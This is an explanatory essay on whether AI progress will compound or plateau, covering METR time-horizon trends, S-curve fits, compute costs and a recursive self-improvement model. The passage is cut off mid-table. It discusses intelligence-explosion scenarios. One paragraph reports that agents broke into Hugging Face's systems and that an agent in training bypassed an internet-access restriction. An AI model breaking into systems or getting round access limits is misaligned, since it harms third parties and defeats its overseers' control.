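# Whether technological change will keep compounding or level off, and how earlier alarm will be judged

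## The question and the possible outcomes

Few technologies have improved as quickly as artificial intelligence (AI) has since about 2020, and the people who study its growth disagree about what will happen next. Some expect progress to speed up because AI systems now help to build their successors. Others expect it to continue at roughly the present rate, or expect the present methods to run into limits. By the middle of the decade, many researchers and company heads were warning publicly about what AI might soon do, and some gave dates. Later readers will judge with hindsight whether those warnings were sound or overblown.

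The disagreement was unusually plain in November 2026. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, started from a finding by her colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Over the previous year, they found, the AI company Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Cotra wrote that if such a speed-up compounds, the naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually every mental task) within a year. Later that month the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, examined the same year using internal data from OpenAI and Google. In that data, models reliably finished research tasks that were minutes long, while the best-known growth charts implied they could finish tasks that were hours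 long. Naam called those charts "wrong, inasmuch as they attempt to portray the real world".

Cotra and Naam are less directly opposed than they sound. Cotra calls her own extrapolation naive, and Naam grants that the charts may be correct about the tests they are based on. Much of their disagreement is about what is growing.

### Capability, effects and expectations

Capability is what AI systems can do when someone sets them a task. Effects are what the systems change in the world, including how people work, what firms produce, and which discoveries or disasters follow. Expectations are what people believe is coming, as shown in forecasts, share prices and public warnings. Any of these can stall while the others rise, so "plateau" means little unless the writer says which one has stopped rising.

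A technology's effects usually come later than its capability. In *My AI Opinions*, published in Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between the arrival of an AI that could do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs and the point when AI actually does half of them. He gives a one-in-four chance that the gap is shorter than three years and even odds that it is shorter than ten. He estimates that personal computers took about twenty years to reach most jobs after becoming invaluable for them. On his odds for AI, if capability passed the 90 per cent mark in 2030, many offices could still look familiar in 2038.

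Expectations move faster, and in both directions. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*. In its scenario, AI agents that write code speed up AI research, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028, according to the summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In December, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group had previously forecast. Antena 3 ran a Romanian retelling of a Guardian story about the change, headlined *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* (roughly, "The end is coming later, AI will not destroy the world any time soon").

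The forecast dates then moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported faster progress in coding than the group had expected, and its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, gave slightly earlier dates. In November Eli Lifland, a member of the group, moved his median date for an AI that could take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027, in a statement reproduced in TheZvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

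Measured capability did not zigzag in this way. Timothy Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate of the longest software tasks the leading model could handle doubled in the two months up to February 2026, to about twelve hours of human work. The estimate is rough, with an error range of 5 to 66 hours for the newer model, but it shows no sign of a stall during the winter when the forecasters were retreating. Someone who stopped reading that January could have concluded that the alarm had been overblown.

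People judge earlier alarm by comparing what they expected with what they later noticed, and most notice dates and effects, since few follow test scores. They can conclude that the alarm was unfounded while capability is still growing, because a deadline passed quietly, adoption was slow, or somebody took precautions in time. People also remember forecasts in simplified form. Kokotajlo has said that his team's own estimates were already later than 2027 when the scenario came out, but readers will check the year in its title. Even if capability levelled off, that would not settle whether the alarm was justified, because existing systems could still do some of the harm that people warned about.

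### Shapes of growth and ways of measuring it

Under exponential growth a quantity grows by the same factor in every equal period, so its doubling time, the time it takes to double, stays constant. Under superexponential growth the doubling time itself gets shorter. Logistic growth, whose graph is the S-curve, looks exponential at first, then slows and approaches a ceiling. Three invented series that start from the same point make the difference visible:

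| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
| Superexponential | 1 | 2 | 6 | 24 | 120 | 720 | 5,040 | 40,320 | 362,880 |
| Logistic (ceiling 100) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 14 | 24 | 39 | 56 | 72 |

The exponential series doubles every year. In the superexponential series, the yearly growth factor rises from two to three to four and so on, which cuts the doubling time from twelve months in the first year to about seven and a half in the second and six in the third. In the logistic series, the ratio of the current level to the room left under the ceiling doubles each year. The level rises fastest at half the ceiling, the inflection point, which it reaches between years 6 and 7 with room for only one more doubling.

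Up to year 3, the exponential and logistic rows differ by only one unit, far less than the error in any real measurement of AI. The early part of an S-curve is therefore very hard to tell from an exponential using the data alone. A single speed-up is also easy to misread. If the doubling time falls from eight months to four and stays there, growth is exponential both before and after the change. Cotra's extrapolation requires a doubling time that keeps shrinking.

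The most widely cited measure of capability is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50 or 80 per cent. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. METR estimates the horizon by running each model on a collection of software tasks and comparing its successes with the tasks' lengths. Lee lists horizons of 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR plots these values on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps upward represent equal multiples, so exponential growth makes a straight line.

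The statistical reanalysis *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) treats a model's time horizon as a precise measure only in relation to one suite of software tasks, so a twelve-hour horizon does not mean that the model can do half of everything a person does in twelve hours. The horizon also depends heavily on the required success rate. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, it was about sixteen hours at 50 per cent and, in the chart Naam uses, four hours at 80 per cent.

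The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Anthropic keeps its own version, AECI. A steady gain in points represents exponential growth. Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to a doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon, so a gain of ten points would mean tasks four times as long.

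Effective compute measures what goes into a model. It is the amount of computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A company that uses four times as much computation and algorithms that are twice as efficient raises its effective compute eightfold.

### Four outcomes

Most published positions on the years to 2030 fall under one of four outcomes. The outcomes overlap because three concern capability and one is mainly about effects.

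*Self-reinforcing acceleration.* In this outcome, AI speeds up AI research so much that each generation of systems arrives sooner than the last. People in the field call the process recursive self-improvement and its runaway form an intelligence explosion. Cotra argues that a doubling of overall progress already implies researchers who work perhaps ten times as fast, and that better models would speed them up further. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo, who thinks the explosion "will be happening in 2027 after all". If METR's researchers are right, AI is accelerating research five months ahead of his scenario.

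In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, chiefly because it was increasingly able to build its next generation. He does not predict that this process will continue unchecked, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he asked for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

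This outcome would be obvious by 2030. AI systems would choose, run and interpret the experiments inside AI companies and outdo top experts at nearly all work that can be done at a computer, and doubling times would have kept falling from 2027 to 2029. If human researchers are still deciding what to try next, the acceleration has not arrived on schedule. The AI Futures forecasters assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so if companies or governments impose one, an uneventful 2030 will be weak evidence against their forecast.

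*Continued fast growth without an explosion.* In September, Naam estimated in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that the self-improvement loop would need to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, because each successive advance takes more effort and computation. He still expects very rapid progress compared with almost any other technology, and he concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

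The economist Noah Smith, who published that essay in his newsletter Noahpinion, is agnostic about the explosion and doubts that it matters as much as people think, because he expects AI to become superhuman in most domains within a fairly small number of years even at the present steady rate. He thinks the dispute depends on whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. The policy writer Dean Ball had written in February, in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, that automated research might only bring faster progress of the familiar kind or might change the nature of AI itself.

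In 2030 the time horizon, or whatever measure has replaced it, would still be doubling at a fairly constant rate, perhaps a faster one than in 2024, and each doubling would cost more than the one before. The effects could still be abrupt in places. Smith points out that once a technology crosses a threshold of usefulness in a line of work, it tends to transform that work quickly and then change it little further, a pattern he describes as "little local Singularities". Some occupations would probably have changed beyond recognition while others had hardly changed.

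*The present methods may plateau early.* Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) raise this as a competing hypothesis in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They argue that an S-curve that levels off in the near future fits METR's data at least as well as an exponential. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long argued that language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence, because predicting text does not give a system a working model of the physical world. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus attributes much of the recent gain to conventional software tools around the models, such as code interpreters and automatic checkers. He therefore sees no proof that spending more on scaling the models themselves will continue the trend.

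A best ECI score in 2030 only a few points above that of 2027 or 2028, despite much larger training runs, would suggest a plateau. The training runs must have grown because a shortage of money or a legal limit could also flatten scores. Such a plateau might not last. Ge, Bastani and Bastani themselves fit two S-curves, one for base models and a later one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. A new method could begin another curve.

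*Growing capability with slow, ordinary adjustment.* The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal technology", one whose effects depend on how quickly people and institutions reorganise around it. In a note of September 2026, Narayanan distinguishes four steps that others treat as one: handing a task to AI, automating a whole process, making faster progress, and setting off an explosion. He cites software as a precedent, because AI already writes nearly all the code for many teams, yet they still need engineers and ship products only moderately faster. He expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is hard to specify but essential to the whole. He therefore expects no sudden break, even if AI can do every task that someone can write down.

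This view is compatible with either fast growth in capability or a plateau. With fast growth, the models of 2030 would be far better than those of 2026, but employment and economic growth would stay within familiar ranges, and human staff would still connect the tasks that AI does. Of the four outcomes, this one is the most likely to lead people to call the earlier alarm "overblown" while capability is still rising. Companies handing whole departments to AI, with no people left to connect the tasks, would be strong evidence against it.

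## Curves fitted to measured AI capability

Three of the four outcomes imply different shapes for the line METR draws through the time horizons of successive models. Acceleration would bend the line upwards, steady growth would keep it straight, and a plateau would flatten it. The conclusions readers can draw from the line depend on how METR obtains each point, which models it counts, and how large a bend must be to stand out from the noise.

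### From timed tasks to a doubling time

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set out METR's method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They began with 170 tasks that a computer can score. The 66 shortest, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take a person between one and thirty seconds. Another 97 take from a minute to thirty hours. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, for example, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes nearly an hour. The remaining seven are machine-learning research problems of eight hours each.

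METR then paid skilled people to do the tasks and timed them. Most were software engineers, machine-learning engineers or security specialists, with about five years' experience on average, and they made more than 800 attempts lasting 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, except for 21 tasks whose length the researchers had to estimate. The people doing the tasks had no background in the particular project, so a "one-hour task" is one that takes a capable newcomer an hour. When METR gave outside contractors some real problems from its own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

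Each AI model attempts each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. The researchers then fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half for any β. The fit uses the h and β that best match the model's passes and failures. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80 per cent success were four to six times shorter than those at 50 per cent. If the ratio is five, a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds at about 80 per cent of 12-minute tasks and 20 per cent of five-hour tasks.

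A model with a 50 per cent chance of success on tasks near its horizon can always succeed on some of them and always fail on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes new measurements, gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks 90 minutes to three hours long. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

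The final step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. For models from GPT-2 in 2019 to o3 in April 2025, the fitted line showed the horizon doubling every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95 per cent interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80 per cent horizon doubled every 204 days.

METR is more confident of the slope than of any single point. If its tasks happen to be unusually hard for AI, every model's horizon comes out too short by a similar factor, which lowers the whole line on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong in late November, supports this. It allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per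 cent in every variation. The horizons were much less stable, since a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Errors that vary with task length are more troublesome because they change the slope of the fitted line. Kwa and colleagues found one when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems whose completion times annotators had estimated. The doubling time was around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The annotators had underestimated how long the easiest problems take, which made the weaker models' horizons too short and made growth look too fast. ErnestScribbler raises a possible bias in the opposite direction. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the times for those tasks would be too short, and recent progress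 would look slower than it was. Testing this would require data that METR has not published.

### How the choice of window changes the forecast

The seven-month doubling time is an average over six years, and Kwa and colleagues already suspected that the pace had changed during that period. o3 was clearly above the long-run trend line. In January, METR (2026) published new estimates for 14 models, using a revised suite of 228 tasks. The doubling time since 2019 was still about 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

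The table below extends each rate from Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025 with a horizon of 320 minutes. The last column shows when the horizon would reach 167 hours, or one month of human work, the milestone Kwa and colleagues used in their forecast.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon at end of 2026 | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 22 hours | July 2028 |
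| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times | 45 hours | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 124 hours | February 2027 |

After little more than a year, the highest forecast is over five times the lowest. Kwa and colleagues had the same problem in 2025. Using their full trend, they estimated that models would reach the one-month horizon around the middle of 2029, but using only the trend for 2024 and 2025, they estimated 2027 or even late 2026. They had low confidence in the second estimate because it used only seven models. Forecasters may mistake a few good releases for a trend if they use a short window, but a longer one combines periods in which companies built models in different ways.

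The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. Since 2023 it was 165 days on the old suite and is 131 on the new one, mainly because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, which made the line steeper. METR considers the new suite better, but it had no strict rule for selecting tasks and thinks the new ones probably differ somewhat in difficulty.

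Later estimates of the doubling time are close to four months. Dror Poleg, who charts METR's results file for 26 models, gives 129 days since 2023 and 188 days for all years. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, also gives four months. The four-month figures match the middle row of the table. They do not show that growth has slowed since the 89-day estimate, because the difference mostly reflects a longer window.

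One new model is not enough to show which row is right. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the three rates imply horizons of about 7, 8 and 9.5 hours for it. METR's estimate of about 12 hours is higher, but its error range starts at 5.3 hours and includes all three. In January, Cotra had predicted a leading horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, slightly above what the long-run trend implied. Seven weeks later, after the Opus 4.6 estimate, Cotra (2026) judged her forecasts for software much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, though she did not take the 12 hours literally.

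A temporary speed-up can also permanently raise capability above its old trend. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, considers two years of 3.5-month doublings followed by a return to the seven-month rate. After those two years, the horizon would be about ten times as long as under the old trend, or roughly two years ahead of schedule. This would be a level shift, meaning a one-time jump followed by the old growth rate. A line fitted to all the years would then overstate future growth, and a line fitted only to the fast years would overstate it even more. The writer expected a slowdown of this kind in 2026 or 2027 and noted that the ECI had also begun to rise about twice as fast in early 2024, so the speed-up was probably not limited to METR's tasks.

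### An S-curve through the same points

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, published by Ge, Bastani and Bastani in February 2026, fitted a sigmoid, or S-curve, to METR's old-suite results for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before publication. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. The typical miss was about 5 minutes for the sigmoid and 18 for the exponential.

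Much of this advantage comes from the choice of error to minimise. METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while the sigmoid is fitted to minimise errors in the horizon itself, and the comparison is also scored on those errors. Suppose a curve predicts half the true horizon for both GPT-4 (5.4 minutes) and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (173 minutes). The two errors are equal in logarithms, because each prediction is off by one doubling. In minutes, the errors are 2.7 and 86.5, so the second counts about a thousand times as much when squared.

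A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the newest models. The sample has five from 2025, with horizons of 56, 94, 109, 138 and 173 minutes. These lie fairly close to a straight line when plotted in minutes against release date, which suits an S-curve better than an exponential, because the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight and an exponential curves upwards. A fit in logarithms gives the earlier models as much weight as these five, and the long climb from two seconds to a few minutes favours the exponential.

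Another result in the paper also suggests how much the choice of error measure matters. One of its more elaborate models, which uses splines (flexible curves that can take almost any smooth shape), scored 512, worse than METR's plain exponential. This is probably because the researchers tuned that model to match success rates on individual tasks, rather than to minimise errors in minutes.

The comparison is also in-sample: it scores each curve on the same AI models used to fit it. A curve with three adjustable numbers will usually pass closer to 15 known points than a curve with two, whether or not it predicts the sixteenth. Ge, Bastani and Bastani acknowledge both weaknesses. They say they aim to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, and they still consider continued exponential growth plausible.

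A sixteenth point was available. Claude Opus 4.5 came out only days after the last model in the sample, and METR's estimate for it on the old suite was 289 minutes. That is above the fitted sigmoid's ceiling, which was about 200 minutes. A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection, and the curve must have been at roughly 100 minutes there, because METR estimated 94 minutes on the same suite for o3, released seven weeks before the fitted inflection, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released a month after it. The Opus 4.5 estimate is not conclusive on its own because its interval, 110 to 1,268 minutes, includes the ceiling.

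Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 or more, were further above the single sigmoid's ceiling. Both estimates come from the new suite, which had raised o3's horizon by 29 per cent and GPT-5's by 55 per cent, so a fair comparison should raise the ceiling too. But the ceiling is still too low after a 55 per cent increase, which brings it to about 310 minutes, just under the lower end of Opus 4.6's interval and less than a third of the estimate for Mythos Preview.

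This test does not rule out the version with separate S-curves for base models and reasoning. Ge, Bastani and Bastani multiply the two curves because reasoning needs a strong base model and makes that model much more useful. In their fit, the base curve passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning curve was due to pass its own on 6 June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and flattens only after that, so the results for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview cannot refute it.

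They also prove, for a simplified case, that when several S-curves with evenly spaced inflections multiply together, the product grows exponentially until the first inflection, grows more slowly until the last, and then levels off. On this view, extending METR's straight line amounts to forecasting that new methods will keep arriving in time. The simplified version cannot explain an acceleration, because the percentage growth of every S-curve falls from the start. The fitted version can, since it adds reasoning as a new factor in September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. A future acceleration would need another new factor, and the curves contain no information about whether one is coming.

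### How long an S-curve can pass for an exponential

The first section's invented series showed that an S-curve and an exponential are nearly identical at the start. A short calculation gives the size of the gap at any later point. Let K be the ceiling and x the time from the inflection, in suitable units. The S-curve is then

S = K / (1 + e^(−x))

Long before the inflection, e^(−x) is so large that the 1 hardly matters, and the curve is practically the same as the exponential E = K·e^x. Dividing one by the other gives

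S / E = 1 / (1 + e^x) = 1 − S/K

If the S-curve has reached a fraction f of its ceiling, it therefore lies exactly that fraction below the exponential it started on. At a tenth of the ceiling it is 10 per cent below, and at the inflection it is half as high. Its growth rate falls in the same proportion. For a horizon that initially doubles every four months, the numbers are as follows:

| Months from inflection | −12 | −8 | −4 | 0 | +4 | +8 | +12 |
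|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ceiling | 11% | 20% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 80% | 89% |
| Exponential divided by S-curve | 1.1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Doubling time at the current rate, in months | 4.5 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 20 | 36 |

METR's interval for Opus 4.5 was 170 to 729 minutes around an estimate of 320, or roughly a factor of two each way. The S-curve at its inflection, when it has reached half its final level, is therefore no further from the exponential than the error bar of one well-measured model. For Opus 4.6, the upper end of the interval was more than five times the estimate. The S-curve would not be that far from the exponential until eight months after its inflection.

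A series of models gives better evidence than one, particularly because METR's errors tend to shift all the estimates in the same direction. At the inflection the doubling time would be eight months instead of four, and the change should start to show in several releases over the following half-year. But forecasters don't know the original exponential. They have to fit one to the same points, so the fitted line will shift partway towards the slowdown they are trying to detect.

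The ceiling is harder still to estimate in advance. A horizon that has reached a tenth of its ceiling is 10 per cent below the exponential. If the ceiling were twice as high, the horizon would be 5 per cent below. Measurements with errors of a factor of two cannot distinguish these cases. METR does not fit logistic curves, partly because small differences in the data produce very different ceilings. It also notes that it has seen no slowdown. This is strong evidence against an inflection a year or more ago, because the doubling time would by now have stretched to three years. It does little to rule out an inflection that is recent or still to come.

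The two-part model's inflection date, June 2026, falls in this blind spot. If the horizon as a whole had followed a single S-curve with that inflection date and an initial doubling time of four months, by late November it would have been between a quarter and a third of what the exponential implied. With error bars like those for Opus 4.6, METR could easily have missed the difference.

### Equal multiples are not equal steps

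The calculations so far have treated every doubling of the horizon as the same amount of progress. The statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian tested that assumption in October 2026 in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. METR fits its curve by assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a person needs. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of that relation from the results.

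Over most of the range they found something close to METR's straight line. But difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, so a system that can do the shorter tasks can also do many of the longer ones. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore takes a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

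Nguyen and Fithian tested their version on groups of tasks left out of the fit. It predicted results better than a refined version of METR's method on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which were largely of GPT-4's generation. Some of the new horizon estimates for these systems fall outside METR's 95 per cent intervals. The methods give nearly the same results for the strongest systems.

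This does not overturn the exponential trend, and Nguyen and Fithian do not claim that it does. They also estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates nearly matched METR's published horizons, and were closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons were. So METR's line seems to follow a fairly steady rise in ability on these tasks, even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

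The physician and researcher Gregory Lewis doubts that anyone can measure the pace of AI progress in this way. His *General capability* (2026) compares measuring AI capability with measuring temperature, where each extra degree adds the same amount of warmth. No measure of AI capability has that property, so in his view statements such as "AI is improving exponentially" or "AI is hitting a wall" lack a proper scale. A simple case supports his view. The share of a fixed set of tasks that successive models can do must follow some kind of S-curve, because it cannot exceed 100 per cent, while the time horizons that METR calculates from the same passes and failures can rise exponentially.

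The objection limits what the trend means but does not make it meaningless. The claim that the length of software tasks models can complete has doubled every few months is definite and could prove false, but it is only about METR's tasks. It does not show that intelligence, or usefulness to an employer, has doubled as well. Extrapolating the trend is also risky. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising in a straight line for tasks longer than those in the present suite, which go up to about 30 hours. Even if ability grew at the same rate, horizons would shoot up and look like an acceleration if difficulty rose more slowly beyond that point, or stall and look like a plateau if it rose more steeply.

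### Where the tests run out

By the spring of 2026 METR's suite had too few hard tasks for the best models. Of its 228 tasks, 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 50 per cent of the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails about as often as it passes. When a model passes nearly everything, the estimate depends on a handful of long tasks with uncertain lengths. Increasing the number of long tasks from 14 to 31 lowered the upper limit for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, but only weeks later the ratio for Opus 4.6 was above five. Since adding Mythos Preview to its chart in May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

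Scores on an ordinary benchmark flatten as they approach 100 per cent, but a time horizon has no upper limit, so when the tasks run out it becomes erratic and can jump as well as stall. The 80 per cent horizon is a useful check because it falls among shorter tasks, of which METR has more. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that at 80 per cent Opus 4.6 lay roughly on the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2, without the leap that had caused excitement at 50 per cent. Since the two measures had risen together until then, part of that leap was probably noise.

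METR responded on 20 November 2026 with an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. This is evidence against the two-part model's plateau from mid-2026, but it does not rule the plateau out because so little time has passed since the supposed inflection.

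The same update found that models were weak at tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can readily train models on coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to train them to choose a research direction, where success is hard to define and may take months to confirm.

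It is unclear how much this gap matters for the trend. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment, and found that models did worse on the messier ones but improved at a similar rate. Even those tasks were scored automatically, so they are weak evidence about work that only a person can assess. Results from companies' own work are also mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' success on two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October, but Naam argues that horizons on such work grow far more slowly than METR's trend implies. There is not yet a growth rate to compare for designing evaluations, because a curve cannot be fitted to a record with no successes.

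## Models of what drives progress and what could stop it

A trend in AI capability can continue only while the inputs that produce it keep growing. METR's trend depends on larger training runs, better algorithms and more researchers, all of which cost money. Unlike a fitted curve, models of these inputs can address when one might run short and whether AI systems that do research could make up for the shortage.

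### What the growth is made of

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) collect the available growth rates in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The computation that companies use to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The world's capacity in AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and the staff of the leading companies grows two- to threefold. Algorithms have also improved, so that matching the text prediction of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, took about 700 times less computation in 2026 than in 2019. A common estimate is that algorithms in general improve threefold each year, though a recent estimate is as high as tenfold.

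In Epoch AI's data, capability as measured by the ECI rises by roughly 15 points for every tenfold increase in effective compute. At that rate, training compute that grows 4.5-fold a year adds about 10 points a year, and algorithms that improve threefold a year add about 7. Compute would then account for a little under 60 per cent of progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a separate estimate, in which compute accounts for 54 per cent of the growth in time horizons.

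If training compute only doubled each year and algorithms kept improving as before, the annual gain would fall from 17 points to under 12. If training compute stopped growing, the gain would be at most 7 points, and probably less, because researchers also need computers to find better algorithms.

### When the inputs could run short

The same exchange rate makes steady progress expensive. To gain 10 points a year from compute alone, a company has to make its largest training run four to five times as big every year, and cheaper chips offset only part of the cost. In a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and compute, the philosopher Toby Ord said he expected the cost of scaling to cause "appreciable slowing" from 2027.

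Spending can't keep growing at its present rate for long. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for the year, 77 per cent more than in 2025. At that growth rate, they would spend $4 trillion in 2029 and $22 trillion in 2032. The United States economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year, so their spending would rise from over 2 per cent of that in 2026 to about 13 per cent in 2029. Spending growth therefore has to slow sharply by the early 2030s unless AI makes the economy much larger, and investors may lose confidence well before then.

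Other inputs could run short earlier. Training compute has grown faster than the supply of chips, so the largest runs have used a rising share of the world's chips or taken longer, and neither trend can continue indefinitely. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note that a run can already last three months or more, and cite an Epoch AI forecast that runs will stop getting longer around 2027. They also expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the present pace of progress after 2028. Companies have partly made up for the shortage of text in mathematics and coding, where a model can generate its own attempts and learn from automatic checks. In a field like biology, the checks may require slow and costly experiments.

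Some limits are political. According to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues quote, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and developers have dropped $85 billion worth of projects in three years. The $85 billion is about an eighth of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026 alone, so opposition has not yet restricted total spending much.

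AI companies have also held themselves back. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in August 2026, Axios reported, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September, after an agent in training bypassed a restriction on internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models and said it would resume only with additional safeguards.

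Pauses like these delay progress without changing its later growth rate. If time horizons double every four months, a complete two-week stop leaves them 8 per cent shorter than they would have been, a difference too small to detect given METR's error bars. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider a lasting limit on pace, by capping how far capabilities may increase within a given period. An effective cap, like the legal speed limits Amodei wants, would instead flatten the trend for years, even without technical obstacles.

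### A model of the feedback loop

Shortages of money and chips would matter much less if AI could improve its own software quickly enough on the chips that already exist. Economists study this possibility with an equation they developed for ordinary technologies:

dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of the software, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and R is research effort. The exponent λ measures how well research effort adds up. At λ = 1, twice the effort brings twice the improvement, and at lower values researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate:

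growth rate = R^λ / A^β

If research effort stays the same, each doubling of efficiency, A, divides the growth rate by 2^β. To keep growth steady, effort has to rise by a factor of 2^(β/λ) every time A doubles. The returns to research, r = λ/β, are the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort. After each doubling of efficiency, companies need four times the effort to keep growth steady if r = 0.5, but 41 per cent more if r = 2.

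As long as people do the research, companies have to hire more of them to supply that effort. If AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers, so research effort R rises in proportion to efficiency A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows the length of successive doublings in months, with λ = 1 and a first doubling of four months.

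| Doubling | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
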